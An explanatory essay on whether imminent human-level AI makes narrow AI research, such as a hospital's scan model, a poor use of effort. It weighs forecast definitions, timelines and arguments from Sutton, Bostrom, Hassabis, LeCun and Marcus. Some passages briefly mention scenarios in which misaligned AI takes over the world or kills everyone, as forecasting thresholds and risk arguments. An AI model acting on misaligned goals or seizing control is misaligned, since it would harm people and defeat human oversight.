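# Is human-level AI close enough to make narrower AI research a poor use of effort?

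## What the question asks

Suppose a hospital research group plans to spend three years building a model that reads one kind of medical scan. It first has to judge whether a general AI system that anyone can rent will read those scans just as well before the three years are up. Groups working on weather, protein structure or crop disease face the same question. Some people in the field think that human-level AI, meaning AI that can do nearly every mental task people can, is now so close that most projects of this kind are a poor use of effort. Others reply that nobody knows the date well enough to plan around it, that specialised work keeps its value whatever the date, or that the field should not be aiming at general AI at all.

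The split between narrow and general AI research is older than the current systems. Before deep learning (training large neural networks on data, the basis of nearly all AI today), engineers built most AI systems by hand, each for a single application. Researchers who still wanted the field's original goal, a machine able to think about any subject, adopted the name artificial general intelligence (AGI), partly to set themselves apart, but they never agreed on a test for it.

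### Narrow and general

Narrow research is work on systems, methods or datasets meant for one task or field. A general system is one model meant to handle many kinds of task. The usual example today is a large language model that can search the web and run code.

Narrow and general AI differ by degree. Models for every sort of medical image and language models with extra training on clinical notes fall between a model that finds wrist fractures and a chatbot that will discuss anything. Architecture doesn't separate narrow from general AI either, since many specialised models are transformers, the same type of neural network as large language models, only smaller.

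General systems are also less even than the word "general" suggests. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, warn that AI may stay exceptional in some domains while struggling in others. (Language models drafted most of their text, which the researchers then checked and revised.) They cite a 2025 attempt by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues to measure generality. Hendrycks's group took ten cognitive domains from a standard psychological model of human intelligence, adapted tests for each, and set a well-educated adult as the standard. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 57%, with long-term memory among the worst gaps. Both models are old now, but the form of the result is still useful. It gives generality as a percentage averaged over ten domains, and scores vary so much between domains that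 the scan group could learn almost nothing about scans from the average.

### Many thresholds under one name

In *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) likens AGI to a cloud on a mountainside. Hikers in the valley can see it plainly, and they are right to plan on roping themselves together for the walk through it. But the mist thickens gradually on the way up, and nobody can name the step at which they entered the cloud. Anyone forecasting a date for AGI has to choose a threshold for what counts, and forecasters have chosen very different ones.

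Three groups set most of the thresholds used in this debate. AI Impacts surveys researchers who publish at the main AI conferences. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers a standing panel of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts in scored tournaments). The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) is a quantitative model of how AI companies might automate their own work.

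| Threshold | Set by | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) | AI Impacts | Unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers |
| Full automation of labour | AI Impacts | Machines could take over every occupation completely |
| AGI | Forecasting Research Institute | AI outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation |
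| Automated Coder | AI Futures Project | The leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | AI Futures Project | AI can do all of AI research and development, with judgement equal to the best human researcher's |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | AI Futures Project | AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |

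Sarma and colleagues use the abbreviation HLMI for two different thresholds in the same report. One comes from an older definition by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, which Luke Muehlhauser used in a 2016 study for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker. It requires a system to do most jobs at least as well as a typical person. The other requires machines to beat human workers on quality and cost at every task. The first is a far lower bar, and a machine might clear it many years earlier.

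Muehlhauser addressed this by breaking the definition into settings that a forecaster can adjust. His version of HLMI could do 95% of the occupations on the US government's list, at the level of the median paid worker, after at most six months of training and for no more than 10,000 times the worker's cost. Someone worried about jobs might prefer 70% of occupations, twelve months of training and a cost equal to the human's. Someone worried about losing control of AI might pick a few occupations, such as AI research and computer security, ask for 90th-percentile skill, and ignore cost. Two people who agree on every fact about AI progress could still give dates decades apart because they chose different settings.

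The surveyed researchers put full automation of labour decades later than HLMI, although the two seem similar because an occupation is a bundle of tasks. It is also unclear whether full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability. Sarma and colleagues treat it as requiring both, while the AI Futures Project paraphrases the condition as occupations becoming fully automatable, which requires only capability.

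The AI Futures Project's first milestones concern work inside an AI company. An AI passes the Automated Coder test if the company would keep the AI when forced to give up either it or the human engineers, even if the engineers are still useful. In the model's exact version, the AI, placed in the company of late 2025 and using 5% of the company's computing power, would be as productive alone as the human coders were without any AI. A system could pass and still be very bad at reading scans. The SAR milestone adds what the group calls research taste, the skill of setting directions, choosing experiments and learning from the results. To reach it, an AI has to match a team in which every researcher is as good as the best one.

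Only TED-AI covers skills beyond AI research, and its exact definition is still limited to desk work. Given three months to prepare and the resources of a large technology company, the system could automate 95% of the jobs in the United States that people do remotely. Jobs such as nursing and plumbing don't count. The modellers concede that their step from skill at AI research to skill at everything else is very rough, which is the step the scan group would most like to know about. The modellers have largely dropped the word AGI as too loose. Where it still appears on their charts, as in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), it means TED-AI.

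A more precise definition can make a forecast easier to check without making it more useful. Prediction sites need questions that somebody can settle, so they narrow the target to things a judge could check. Sarma and colleagues think this probably makes the sites' dates earlier than those from surveys with broader definitions, because a narrow target is easier to meet. Ord deliberately chose a loose threshold, AI powerful enough to take over the world if its goals were wrong and to double the rate of scientific and technological progress. A reader objected that AI could reach such loose milestones at different times, and that people would argue for years over whether it had reached them. Ord agreed that they were vague, but said that with a precise target, such as 99% of remote jobs, forecasters get stuck on the final 1%. Some of those jobs may stay with people because of legal responsibility,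 which has little to do with what he wants to forecast.

Two forecasters may also seem to disagree because they are dating different events. Sarma and colleagues distinguish when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, from when it is widely used in products and when it begins to have measurable effects on the economy or security. AI researchers tend to forecast the existence of a capability and economists its effects, so a researcher can predict early AGI, an economist can predict no large change in employment until much later, and both can be right. The gap may be long, as it was when American factories adopted electricity and productivity gains across the sector lagged by two to four decades. It may also be short, since software spreads through the cloud almost at once. The scan group cares about a date somewhere in between, when it can get the system, afford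 it and use it on patients' data.

### How to read a forecast

A forecast of when AI will reach a stated level is called a timeline, and it is usually published as a single year. That year is normally a median, the date by which the forecaster thinks AI is as likely as not to have reached that level. For a group, the median is the middle answer, with half the members giving earlier dates and half giving later ones.

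For planning, the scan group needs the chance that human-level AI arrives by a particular deadline, and a median leaves out most of that information. Two invented forecasters, Anna and Ben, both have a median of eight years from now. Anna gives a 10% chance of arrival within two years, 20% within three and 90% within forty. Ben gives 1% within three years, 10% within six and 90% within eleven. Their 80% intervals, which run from the 10% point to the 90% point, are two to forty years for Anna and six to eleven for Ben. If Anna is right, the system has a one-in-five chance of arriving before the scan model does. If Ben is right, the group can mostly ignore that possibility until the model is in use.

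Most real distributions look more like Anna's. They rise quickly to a peak (the mode, or single most likely year) and then trail off over decades, so the median falls well after the peak. The mode is easy to mistake for a prediction. Ord works through the TED-AI forecast of Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, who gave only a 27% chance of arrival by his own most likely year.

According to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), the Guardian and several other newspapers compared the group's old most likely year (the mode) with a newer median and reported the difference as a change of mind. The forecasters had moved their estimates later, but some of the reported shift was only the difference between a mode and a median. Ord complains that most people treat a named year as the point when they can start objecting that the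 predicted event hasn't happened.

Forecasts also depend on conditions that people often leave out when quoting them. Müller and Bostrom told their respondents to assume that science would continue without major negative disruption. The AI Futures forecasters say in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that their dates now assume progress as fast as is technically feasible, without governments intervening to slow it. They admit that they had been unclear about this before, and that some of them had been making a different assumption from the one their documentation implied. They also publish both the model's raw output and each forecaster's adjusted estimate, and a quoted date may be either.

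### Three premises

The claim that narrower AI research is a poor use of effort assumes that human-level AI will arrive soon, that it will replace the narrower research, and that the effort has better uses. Any one of these premises can be false even if the other two are true.

The arrival premise is that human-level AI will come within the period that matters to the project. For the scan group, that period is longer than three years because most of the benefit comes while doctors are using the finished model.

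The replacement premise is that human-level AI, once it exists, will do what the narrow work would have done or make that work pointless. Suppose human-level AI arrives in year two, but the group planned to spend most of its time collecting and labelling rare-disease scans that nobody else has. The new system may need those scans as much as the old model did. Or it may run the group's model as a tool because that costs less than reading each image itself. In either case, the group has no reason to stop just because human-level AI arrives early.

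The better-use premise concerns opportunity cost, which is what the same effort would have achieved in its best other use. Even if the arrival and replacement premises are both true, the advice to switch can still be wrong. If human-level AI would overtake the group's next-best project too, switching gains nothing, and the scan model might at least have helped some patients in the meantime. Anyone making the claim therefore needs to name an alternative that this group could do well.

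The conclusion can hold without the arrival premise. A general system well short of human level might already read the scans better than anything the group could build, while still failing at many other jobs. Whatever share of occupations a definition of HLMI requires, Muehlhauser expected AI to be vastly better than people at many or most of the others by the time it reached human level at the last one. If he is right, replacement will come field by field, in some fields long before anyone announces human-level AI. The scan group could choose its own values for his settings: one task, the skill of a specialist who reads these scans daily, a few months to adapt the system, and a price per scan that the hospital can pay. None of the thresholds in the table has those settings, so a forecast for any of them is only indirect evidence about the date the group needs.

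## The case that narrower AI research is becoming a poor use of effort

People who would tell the scan group to stop give four main reasons: general methods will overtake its work, a later machine could do the work instead, building that machine first would achieve more, and there is too little time left for anything except making AI safe. Only some of these reasons depend on human-level AI being close.

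### Cheaper computation

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Rich Sutton argued from the history of AI research. He is one of the founders of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error. He points out that the price of computation has fallen exponentially for decades. Because a research project lasts only a few years, researchers tend to plan around the computers they have. With a fixed amount of computation, building in what human experts know is about the only way to get a better result. But soon after a typical project would have ended, far more computation becomes available, and any method that can use it pulls ahead.

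Sutton describes four stages that he thinks AI researchers keep going through:

1. They build their own knowledge of a problem into a system.
2. The system improves in the short term, and they find the work satisfying.
3. Progress levels off, and the built-in knowledge begins to hold it back.
4. A breakthrough comes from the opposite approach, which puts more and more computation into search (trying out many possibilities) and learning.

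Sutton calls building human knowledge into AI programs "a colossal waste of researcher's time". In chess, most researchers were writing programs that used human understanding of the game when a machine based on massive search beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. The same thing happened in Go about twenty years later. In a 1970s speech recognition contest sponsored by the US defence research agency DARPA, statistical methods beat programs that relied on knowledge of phonemes and the human vocal tract. Vision researchers used to write programs that looked for edges and other features the researchers had chosen, and Sutton says the field has since discarded all of this.

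This is hard to use against the scan group because some of the winning systems Sutton cites were extremely narrow. Deep Blue, the 1997 machine, could only play chess. In a Stanford interview published by McDowell (2026), Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, says he was more impressed by its opponent, Kasparov, who could hold his own against a supercomputer and also speak five languages. Hassabis describes Deep Blue as a set of hand-picked rules of thumb with brute-force search on top, and thinks something was missing from it. Sutton sees Deep Blue as a win for a general method and Hassabis sees it as showing how little a narrow system can do, but they can both be right because a general method can produce a narrow system.

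If the scan group writes rules for what a fracture looks like, Sutton's argument applies in full. But if it trains a standard neural network on a large collection of labelled scans, it is already following his advice. Anyone who thinks the group should still stop must also claim that one model trained on nearly everything will beat a model trained in much the same way on scans alone, and Sutton's examples don't establish that.

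*Advice for a (young) investigator in the first and last days* (Sohl-Dickstein, 2025) comes closer to making the further claim. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, was giving career advice to an audience that included neuroscientists. He most wanted them to avoid spending two years on hard work that they could have done in three days by starting two years later. He told them to stay away from problems that larger models will solve anyway, and to choose work that becomes more useful as models improve. Basic datasets and experiments that are hard to repeat pass his test, so the scan group's rare-disease images might pass even if its model didn't.

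Some researchers have already lost their topics to more general AI. In Quanta Magazine's 2025 oral history of natural language processing (the study of how to make computers handle human language), R. Thomas McCoy says that someone else's work commonly ends a single project, but that ChatGPT ended entire types of research. Iz Beltagy of the Allen Institute for AI recalls that many of the problems people were working on disappeared in a day. These researchers changed course because of a system they could try themselves, rather than a forecast.

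Sutton's argument therefore depends on the replacement premise and part of the better-use premise, since he assumes that people could have spent their time on search and learning instead. It doesn't depend on the arrival premise, because all his examples happened without human-level AI, and similar cases would keep occurring even if it were fifty years away, as long as computation kept getting cheaper.

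### Work that a later machine could do

The philosopher Nick Bostrom opens the final chapter of *Superintelligence* (2014) with a colleague's joke that a Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, shows that the winner was capable of doing something important and didn't do it. In *Superintelligence odds and ends V*, Haggstrom (2014) quotes the passage at length and defends it, although he is a mathematician himself and expected his colleagues to be angry.

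Bostrom argues that a discovery makes information available earlier than it would otherwise have been. The discovery is therefore worth only what people gain by having the information sooner, which may be much less than the information itself is worth. If the scan group finishes its model in year three and a general system would have matched it in year five, the group has contributed two years of better readings.

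He then brings in superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, which would be better than any living thinker at the fundamental questions of science and philosophy. So people could leave some of those questions for a while to "our hopefully more competent successors", and work on making sure there are such successors. He suggests that some of the best minds might move to problems where it matters whether the answer comes a little sooner, though he says in a footnote that he isn't telling everyone to give up pure mathematics.

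Much narrow AI research does fairly well on this test. Bostrom says that a slightly earlier solution can be immensely valuable when people use it at once. A hospital would start using a working scan model straight away. His argument is much stronger against specialised work with a distant payoff, such as a theory of image texture that nobody will apply for fifteen years.

Haggstrom found a puzzle in Bostrom's accounting. Two groups of mathematicians announced proofs of the same result, Parisi's conjecture, on the same day. Suppose that without either group the proof would have taken another ten years. Neither group made the proof arrive sooner, because the other would have announced it that day anyway, so on Bostrom's accounting each group's work was worth nothing. Yet together they brought the proof forward by a decade. Similarly, if five hospitals are building the same scan model, each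 can correctly conclude that its own effort adds little, but if all five then stop, patients get no model. Bostrom's accounting can help one researcher choose a project when everyone else's plans are fixed, but it is a poor way to judge narrow research as a whole.

A commenter under Haggstrom's post objected that nobody can tell when a result will be needed. Google's early method for ranking web pages relied on the Perron–Frobenius theorem, which was roughly a century old. The commenter said that finding the theorem fifty years later would have done no harm but finding it two hundred years later would have, and that it is hard to see who could have judged this in advance. Haggstrom replied that researchers have to set priorities under uncertainty. That's true, but it is still risky to assume that a result can wait.

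Bostrom's argument needs all three premises. Each extra year before the general system arrives weakens the argument further, because it gives people another year to use what they have found. If the system arrived in year thirty instead of year five, the scan group could claim twenty-seven years of use, provided nobody else built the model in the meantime.

### Building the tool first

Hassabis pitched DeepMind to investors in 2010 as a plan to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else. He told the Stanford audience that he meant this literally. He wanted to build AGI and use it mainly to answer the big questions in science and medicine. He had been interested in nearly all of them since he was young, but there were too many for one lifetime, so he decided to build a tool that would help experts in every field work faster.

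A scientist with forty working years who spends twenty of them building a tool breaks even if the tool doubles their speed for the other twenty. If thousands of other scientists can use the tool too, it makes up for the lost time much sooner. Hassabis's argument is stronger than Bostrom's in one respect, because it only requires the tool to make scientists faster, not to replace them.

But DeepMind didn't wait until it had finished step one. It started with Atari games, moved on to Go, and began work on AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as soon as its program AlphaGo had beaten the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Hassabis calls AlphaFold a specialised system that borrows many ideas from general ones. He would have preferred to build AGI in a shared research facility modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory, even if it took perhaps ten years longer, while people used parts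 of the technology in specialised systems that cure diseases. He also thinks there should be twenty AlphaFolds by now. So the best-known advocate of solving intelligence first doesn't think specialised work should wait for it, even though he expects AGI in about 2030.

His plan also suited a founder with unusual skills at a time when few people took AGI seriously. It's much less obvious advice now that large companies are spending enormous sums on general AI, and three more people from a hospital would barely speed up its arrival. Bostrom's accounting applies here too, since doing work on general AI that somebody else would have done next month only brings the result about a month sooner. Sohl-Dickstein similarly warns his audience that if everyone who hears about a project agrees it's a good idea, ten other groups are probably doing it, and even winning the race to publish would waste the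 winner's skills.

Bringing general AI forward also may not be good at all. Haggstrom, replying to a comment, was very doubtful about a big general push on AI research and didn't think Bostrom was asking for one. They both wanted more of the people in AI to work on keeping it under control.

The case for building the tool first depends mostly on the better-use premise. It needs only a mild form of the replacement premise. Human-level AI has to arrive soon enough to help with the problems the researcher cares about, but that could mean decades, so a later date weakens the case only a little. Hassabis had been working towards AGI for years when he made his pitch, and he says he would have spent his life on it somewhere even if DeepMind had failed.

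### When little time is left

The argument from urgency is that general AI may arrive within a few years, that it could do great harm, and that too few skilled people are working to prevent that harm. Sohl-Dickstein told his audience of neuroscientists that safety research is still quite a small field and that governments are desperate for people who understand the technology. Few people who build AI want a government job, because the work is stressful and political, the pay is lower, and they would have to give up research. Someone willing to take one could have a great deal of influence. He advised the neuroscientists to use their training to study how AI models think, and admitted that the advice was partly selfish.

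Sohl-Dickstein also described a graduate student who expected AGI in about three years. Later in the same conversation, the student talked about finishing a PhD in a couple of years, finding a postdoctoral job and then seeing what faculty positions were open. Sohl-Dickstein complained that the student believed the forecast only while discussing it over beers.

The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz made a more careful version of the argument in autumn 2026, after the AI Futures Project's forecasters had moved their Superhuman AI Researcher milestone to 2027. He thinks superintelligence in 2027 is a real possibility, and that any plan that assumes more time is a bad one. But he says the same of a plan that assumes 2027 and has no fallback if AI takes longer. That second objection would apply to a specialist who gave up any chance of returning to their field to spend one year on AI safety.

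Someone unsure when human-level AI will arrive has two reasons to give early scenarios extra weight. If it comes soon, it will probably resemble today's systems, so researchers have a better idea of which safety work will be useful. An extra year of safety work now also matters more if AI comes soon, because far fewer people will have worked on safety by then. A fairly modest chance of early arrival can therefore justify switching to safety work, at least for someone who would be good at it.

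A few people have acted on this. Futurism reports that Alice Blair, who enrolled at MIT in 2023, left because she feared that AGI might kill her before she could graduate. She now works as a technical writer at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. Nikola Jurković, a Harvard graduate who had been active in a student AI safety club, was sympathetic. He said that if AI is about to automate your career by the end of the decade, every year at college takes a year from an already short career. Blair's case is weak evidence that specialists are leaving their fields because of forecasts, since giving up a degree is a smaller step than abandoning an established line of research with a team and a dataset.

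Sohl-Dickstein's own list of projects is better evidence about what follows from short timelines. He was telling people to plan for machines that could do researchers' intellectual work within about two to five years. Yet the first item on his list is AI for science, with examples that include modelling the inside of fusion reactors, weather, new materials and large groups of neurons, all narrow projects by any ordinary definition. He objects to projects that are slow or redundant, or that a bigger model will solve anyway. He finds it horrifying but probably true that short timelines favour targeted work by fairly large teams over open-ended exploration.

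The urgency argument depends on the arrival premise more than any other argument does. If human-level AI were forty years away, safety research would still be worth doing, but there would be no reason to drop all other work for it this year. The argument also depends on the better-use premise, but not on the replacement premise, because the scan model could keep all its value and still be less important than preventing a disaster.

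### Does AI make other work pointless?

A stronger claim has become common among people who compare charitable causes, such as animal welfare and global health. The claim is that AI will soon make work on anything other than AI useless, or nearly so. Those who say this have three different futures in mind.

In the hopeful scenario, people build superintelligent AI that is aligned, meaning that it does what they want it to, and it solves the other problems. It cures malaria, so nobody needs a malaria charity. Critics answer that if the cure takes five years, the lives a charity saves in those years still count. They also point out that the same argument would count against AI safety research, since the AI could presumably solve that too. And an invention is only one part of a solution. Good HIV drugs already exist, but patients lose access to them when governments cut the funding. An AI might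 invent cheap lab-grown meat that people don't want to eat, while farming companies use AI of their own to make factory farms more profitable. The AI may also lack basic facts that people can collect more cheaply. To find out how often farmed chickens get a particular foot disease, sending somebody to look could remain cheaper than filling the sheds with sensors.

These replies work better for charities than for narrow AI research. Most of the scan group's work is technical invention, where AI is likely to be strongest, and nobody is trying to make fractures harder to see. The replies do hold for the rest of the job, such as collecting images, getting approval from regulators and persuading doctors to use the result.

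In the second future, misaligned AI kills everyone or leaves the world in a terrible state, and improvements to scans no longer matter. A nuclear war would have much the same effect, but few people think everyone should work on preventing one. The two risks differ mainly in probability. In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at about one in ten from AI and one in a thousand from nuclear weapons. A one-in-ten chance is a strong reason for more people to work on AI safety, but it reduces the expected value of the scan model by only about a tenth, even if the catastrophe comes before anyone has used the model.

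In the third future, AI changes the world so much that present plans no longer make sense, so it is best to save resources and wait. *The future will be weirder than that*, a post on a forum about effective charity, applies this argument to projects meant to help animal advocates adapt to AI. Workshops on how to use AI "have an expiration date", because people need less teaching as the systems get smarter. Critics reply that there's always a case for waiting until more is known, and that skilled people leave a field while it waits. Some knowledge, such as what causes a chicken to suffer, would also still hold after the change. The argument for waiting would apply to AI safety research too, since today's safety plans may suit future systems just as badly.

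Forecasts of total disruption have failed before. Bertrand Russell wrote in 1951 that, unless something quite unforeseeable happened, the century would end in human extinction, a return to barbarism or a single world government. None of these happened, and the older work on diplomacy and conventional weapons continued to matter.

Someone who wants the scan group to switch can accept nearly all of these objections. AI might reduce the expected value of other work by half, or by 90%, without making any of it useless. Even if it doesn't reduce that value at all, work on AI could still be more important. Whether to switch depends on how the scan model's remaining value compares with what each member of the group could do instead. The group's best programmer might have something better to do than finish the model, even if a radiologist with no gift for safety research may not.

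## The case that narrower AI research remains worth doing

The people who would tell the scan group to carry on disagree about much else. Some think human-level AI is a long way off. Others think it may be close, and defend narrow systems because they fear general ones. Still others care little about when it arrives, either because they object to building it or because they expect hospitals to take years to use whatever the AI companies build.

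### Human-level AI is not near

Yann LeCun designed the convolutional neural network, a type of model still used to read medical scans, in the late 1980s. He left Meta after twelve years as its chief AI scientist and raised a reported $1 billion for a new company, AMI Labs. At a Paris conference in July 2026, he granted that large language models are useful and pass exams, but said they won't lead to real intelligence (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). In September, he again said at Sciences Po that they are not a viable path to human-like intelligence (Alliancy, 2026, *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine*). LeCun has a company to promote, but he was already arguing for a different kind of AI in 2022, while still at Meta.

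LeCun wants AI to have a world model, an internal picture of how things behave that it can use to predict what will happen next. A language model learns mostly by predicting the next word. His alternative learns to predict a compressed description of a scene, leaving out details nobody could forecast, such as the movement of every leaf on a tree.

He supports this by comparing a language model with a four-year-old. Kiến Thức's *“Bố già AI” bác bỏ khả năng AI thông minh ngang con người* gives the figures. A large model might train on 20 trillion tokens (pieces of words), or about 60 terabytes of text. A child has been awake for roughly 16,000 hours by the age of four, and at two megabytes a second the eyes deliver around 100 terabytes. So the child has taken in more data, most of it about the physical world. Bytes are a crude measure, since one moment of vision is nearly the same as the next,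 and blind children also learn how the world works. And a system trained only on text might be very bad at plumbing but still able to do desk work, which is all that the AI Futures Project's TED-AI threshold requires.

Sceptics also argue that language models lack continual learning. Developers normally leave a trained model's internal settings fixed while people use it, so it can read notes about past mistakes but doesn't absorb a job over a year as a new radiologist does. They also complain that neural networks need far more examples than people do. DeepMind's StarCraft program AlphaStar learned from 971,000 games played by people before it began playing against itself. The need for so many examples is a real obstacle for rare diseases, where few scans exist, but it hinders the scan group's own neural network at least as much.

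In a 2024 lecture, LeCun used a formula to argue that language models must fail at long answers. If each step has a probability *e* of going wrong, an answer of *n* steps has a (1 − *e*)ⁿ chance of being right. With an error rate of 1%, that chance is 37% after 100 steps and less than 1% after 500. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), a position paper that LeCun co-wrote, repeats this argument. But the formula assumes that errors are independent and that nothing corrects them. If a checking program repairs nine mistakes out of ten, the error rate falls to 0.1% and the chance of a correct 100-step answer rises to about 90%.

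Companies have since built many checking programs. A columnist who sets up AI systems for businesses writes in Infobae's *“La gran mentira” de la IA* (2026) that until 2025, a model left alone for ten steps would lose its way, declaring a job finished without checking anything or forgetting the middle of a long one. Developers dealt with such failures partly through a harness, the ordinary software around a model that chooses what information it receives and runs the commands the model generates. In March 2026, Anthropic accidentally published the code of its programming assistant, Claude Code. The code had more than 500,000 lines, and researchers in Abu Dhabi and London estimated that 98.4% of it was infrastructure around a simple loop.

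Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, sees the harness as his own idea, adopted by people who won't admit it. He has argued for more than twenty years that neural networks alone aren't enough, and in March 2022 he wrote an article saying deep learning was hitting a wall. He proposed combining it with symbolic AI, in which programmers write explicit rules. He has a point about how companies now build these systems, but the rules in a harness mostly manage tools, permissions and memory, while the model supplies the expert knowledge. And if ordinary software can fix many of the failures he described, those failures were weaker evidence than he thought that human-level AI is far away.

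Several of Marcus's claims have become less relevant as AI has changed. In *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, Marcus (2025) wrote that pure scaling, meaning making models bigger and training them on more data, had failed to produce AGI after about half a trillion dollars of investment. By November 2026 he was saying that companies no longer rely on pure scaling, so even if he was right about it, we can infer little from that about what they will build next. When GPT-5 came out in August 2025, Marcus saw it as confirming his old complaints, including one about chess and missing world models. A year later OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. In *On Progress Toward AGI*, Physics Forums user gleem quotes Marcus's first reaction, which was that Astra looked like a genuine advance and that it was vindicating to see it create and manipulate symbolic world models. That may well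 vindicate the approach he recommended, but it also removes one of his reasons for doubting that the companies were making progress.

Marcus also forecast in *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026* that AGI wouldn't arrive in 2026 or 2027, and doubted that many people would still publicly disagree. But Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, personally believes the company has reached AGI, and Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, posted that AGI had arrived. Both have products to sell, and Marcus replied that Huang had given no evidence and no definition.

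Those who expect human-level AI soon, or think it is already here, answer that the sceptics keep changing the standard. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* makes this complaint about Marcus, who helped write the ten-domain definition of AGI from Hendrycks's group but then turned to ten requirements from a bet he had made. Forrester's analysts think several of those requirements look more like superintelligence. Earlier in 2026, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, had given the sceptics' answer that high benchmark scores are often easy to game and that "general" was always supposed to mean flexible in the real world.

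The scan group doesn't need to settle this argument. The sceptics dispute only the premise that human-level AI is close, and Astra's successor could read scans better than the group's model even if Marcus is right that Astra isn't AGI. Their case most strongly supports projects that only a very flexible system could overtake.

### The goal itself is faulty

A second objection is that AGI is a bad goal for the field, whether or not anyone can build it. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) argue this in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, where they name six "traps" that make it harder to choose good research goals. They think all six exist elsewhere in AI research and that talk of AGI makes each of them worse.

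| Trap | What goes wrong | One of their examples |
|---|---|---|
| Illusion of consensus | A shared word hides disagreement about goals | Journalists and researchers repeat claims about AGI as if everyone meant the same thing by it |
| Supercharging bad science | Vague concepts lead to claims that nobody can refute | Researchers call a model's skill at linking objects to their surroundings "imagination" |
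| Presuming value-neutrality | People treat political or ethical choices as purely technical | Definitions of "universal intelligence" leave out which abilities are worth having |
| Goal lottery | Luck or incentives pick a goal that has little merit | Researchers chase top benchmark scores because these bring money and prestige |
| Generality debt | Developers use a tool's flexibility to put off hard decisions | Nobody can test a system under normal operating conditions if its makers say it works anywhere |
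| Normalized exclusion | Affected people and experts from other fields have no say | OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly agreed to define AGI by $100 billion in profits |

Generality debt is the trap that matters most to the scan group. A group building a model for one kind of scan has to decide early on which patients it is for, which machines took the images, and whether a missed fracture is worse than a false alarm. It can then test whether the model meets those requirements. A company selling one model for everything can leave these decisions and tests to the hospital, which then has to do them itself or use the model without them.

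Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend that researchers state their scientific, engineering and social goals precisely enough for others to judge them. They also want pluralism, with many goals and many routes to each, and suggest spreading computing power more evenly instead of putting most of it into AGI. They want more people involved in setting goals, including users, specialists from other fields and the workers who label data. In support of pluralism, they note that the field neglected deep learning for decades while industry invested heavily in expert systems, programs built from specialists' hand-written rules. That history is also a reason to keep some AGI research going, since AGI was an unfashionable goal until recently.

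They consider keeping AGI as the goal but defining it better. One proposal divides AGI into levels, like the official levels for self-driving cars. They admit they can't rule out a version of AGI that avoids the traps. But they think people want AGI as a goal because it gives the field a single vision, which conflicts with having many specific goals. They also think the word attracts hype however carefully anyone defines it. If the field must have one overarching goal, they would choose supporting and benefiting human beings.

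Anyone who expects human-level AI soon can accept much of this argument and still say that it doesn't matter. Companies can reach a goal even if it is a bad one, and those with the most computing power are unlikely to drop it because of a conference paper. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also give many examples of each trap but don't compare AGI research with narrow research, where people chase benchmark scores too. Their argument bears on the better-use premise, and it is more useful to a funder deciding what to support than to a group worried about being overtaken.

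Goldfeder and colleagues take the objection further, arguing that even human intelligence is not general, and propose a replacement. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player ever, but ordinary computer programs beat him easily. The researchers conclude that people are bad at chess and that we call Carlsen good only by comparison with the rest of us. They see human intelligence as a set of skills specialised for survival, together with an ability to learn more within a limited range.

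They prefer the goal of Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI), which they define as AI that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks that humans can't do. They would measure it by how quickly it learns something new. They argue that a list of tests, however long, would never be complete, because the skills one could test are endless. They don't say who decides which tasks are useful.

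Goldfeder and colleagues begin their case for specialisation with the "No Free Lunch" theorem, that no learning method is best for every possible problem. They add that resources are finite, so as a developer divides a fixed amount of energy among more and more tasks, each task's share shrinks towards zero. Training on several tasks at once can also cause negative transfer, where improving a model at one task makes it worse at another. Some large "general" models already send each query to a specialised part of the network. Goldfeder and colleagues conclude that different AIs should fold proteins and laundry.

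The theorem is weaker support than it seems, because it gives equal weight to every possible problem, and most of those are patternless noise that nobody would want solved. Real tasks have a lot in common, and a model that has learned about edges and shadows from ordinary photographs may need fewer X-rays to train on. The argument about dividing up energy is misleading for the same reason, because what a system learns on one task can help with the next. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that training on related tasks can help, so it takes experiments to show whether a scan model gains or loses from sharing a network with all the other tasks.

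They are more convincing when they reconcile specialisation with Sutton's case for computation over built-in expertise. They accept his argument but distinguish knowing about a subject from concentrating on it. As computation gets cheaper, the builders of a protein model may need to know less about proteins, but they can still get better results by training the model only on proteins.

Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk both replied that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. Nobody claims that a brain is good at every conceivable problem, but Hassabis says it could learn anything a computer can compute, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that no brain ever has enough of these, so people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. They are right, but much of the disagreement is about what "general" means, and a machine as limited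 as a human brain could still take over a great many jobs.

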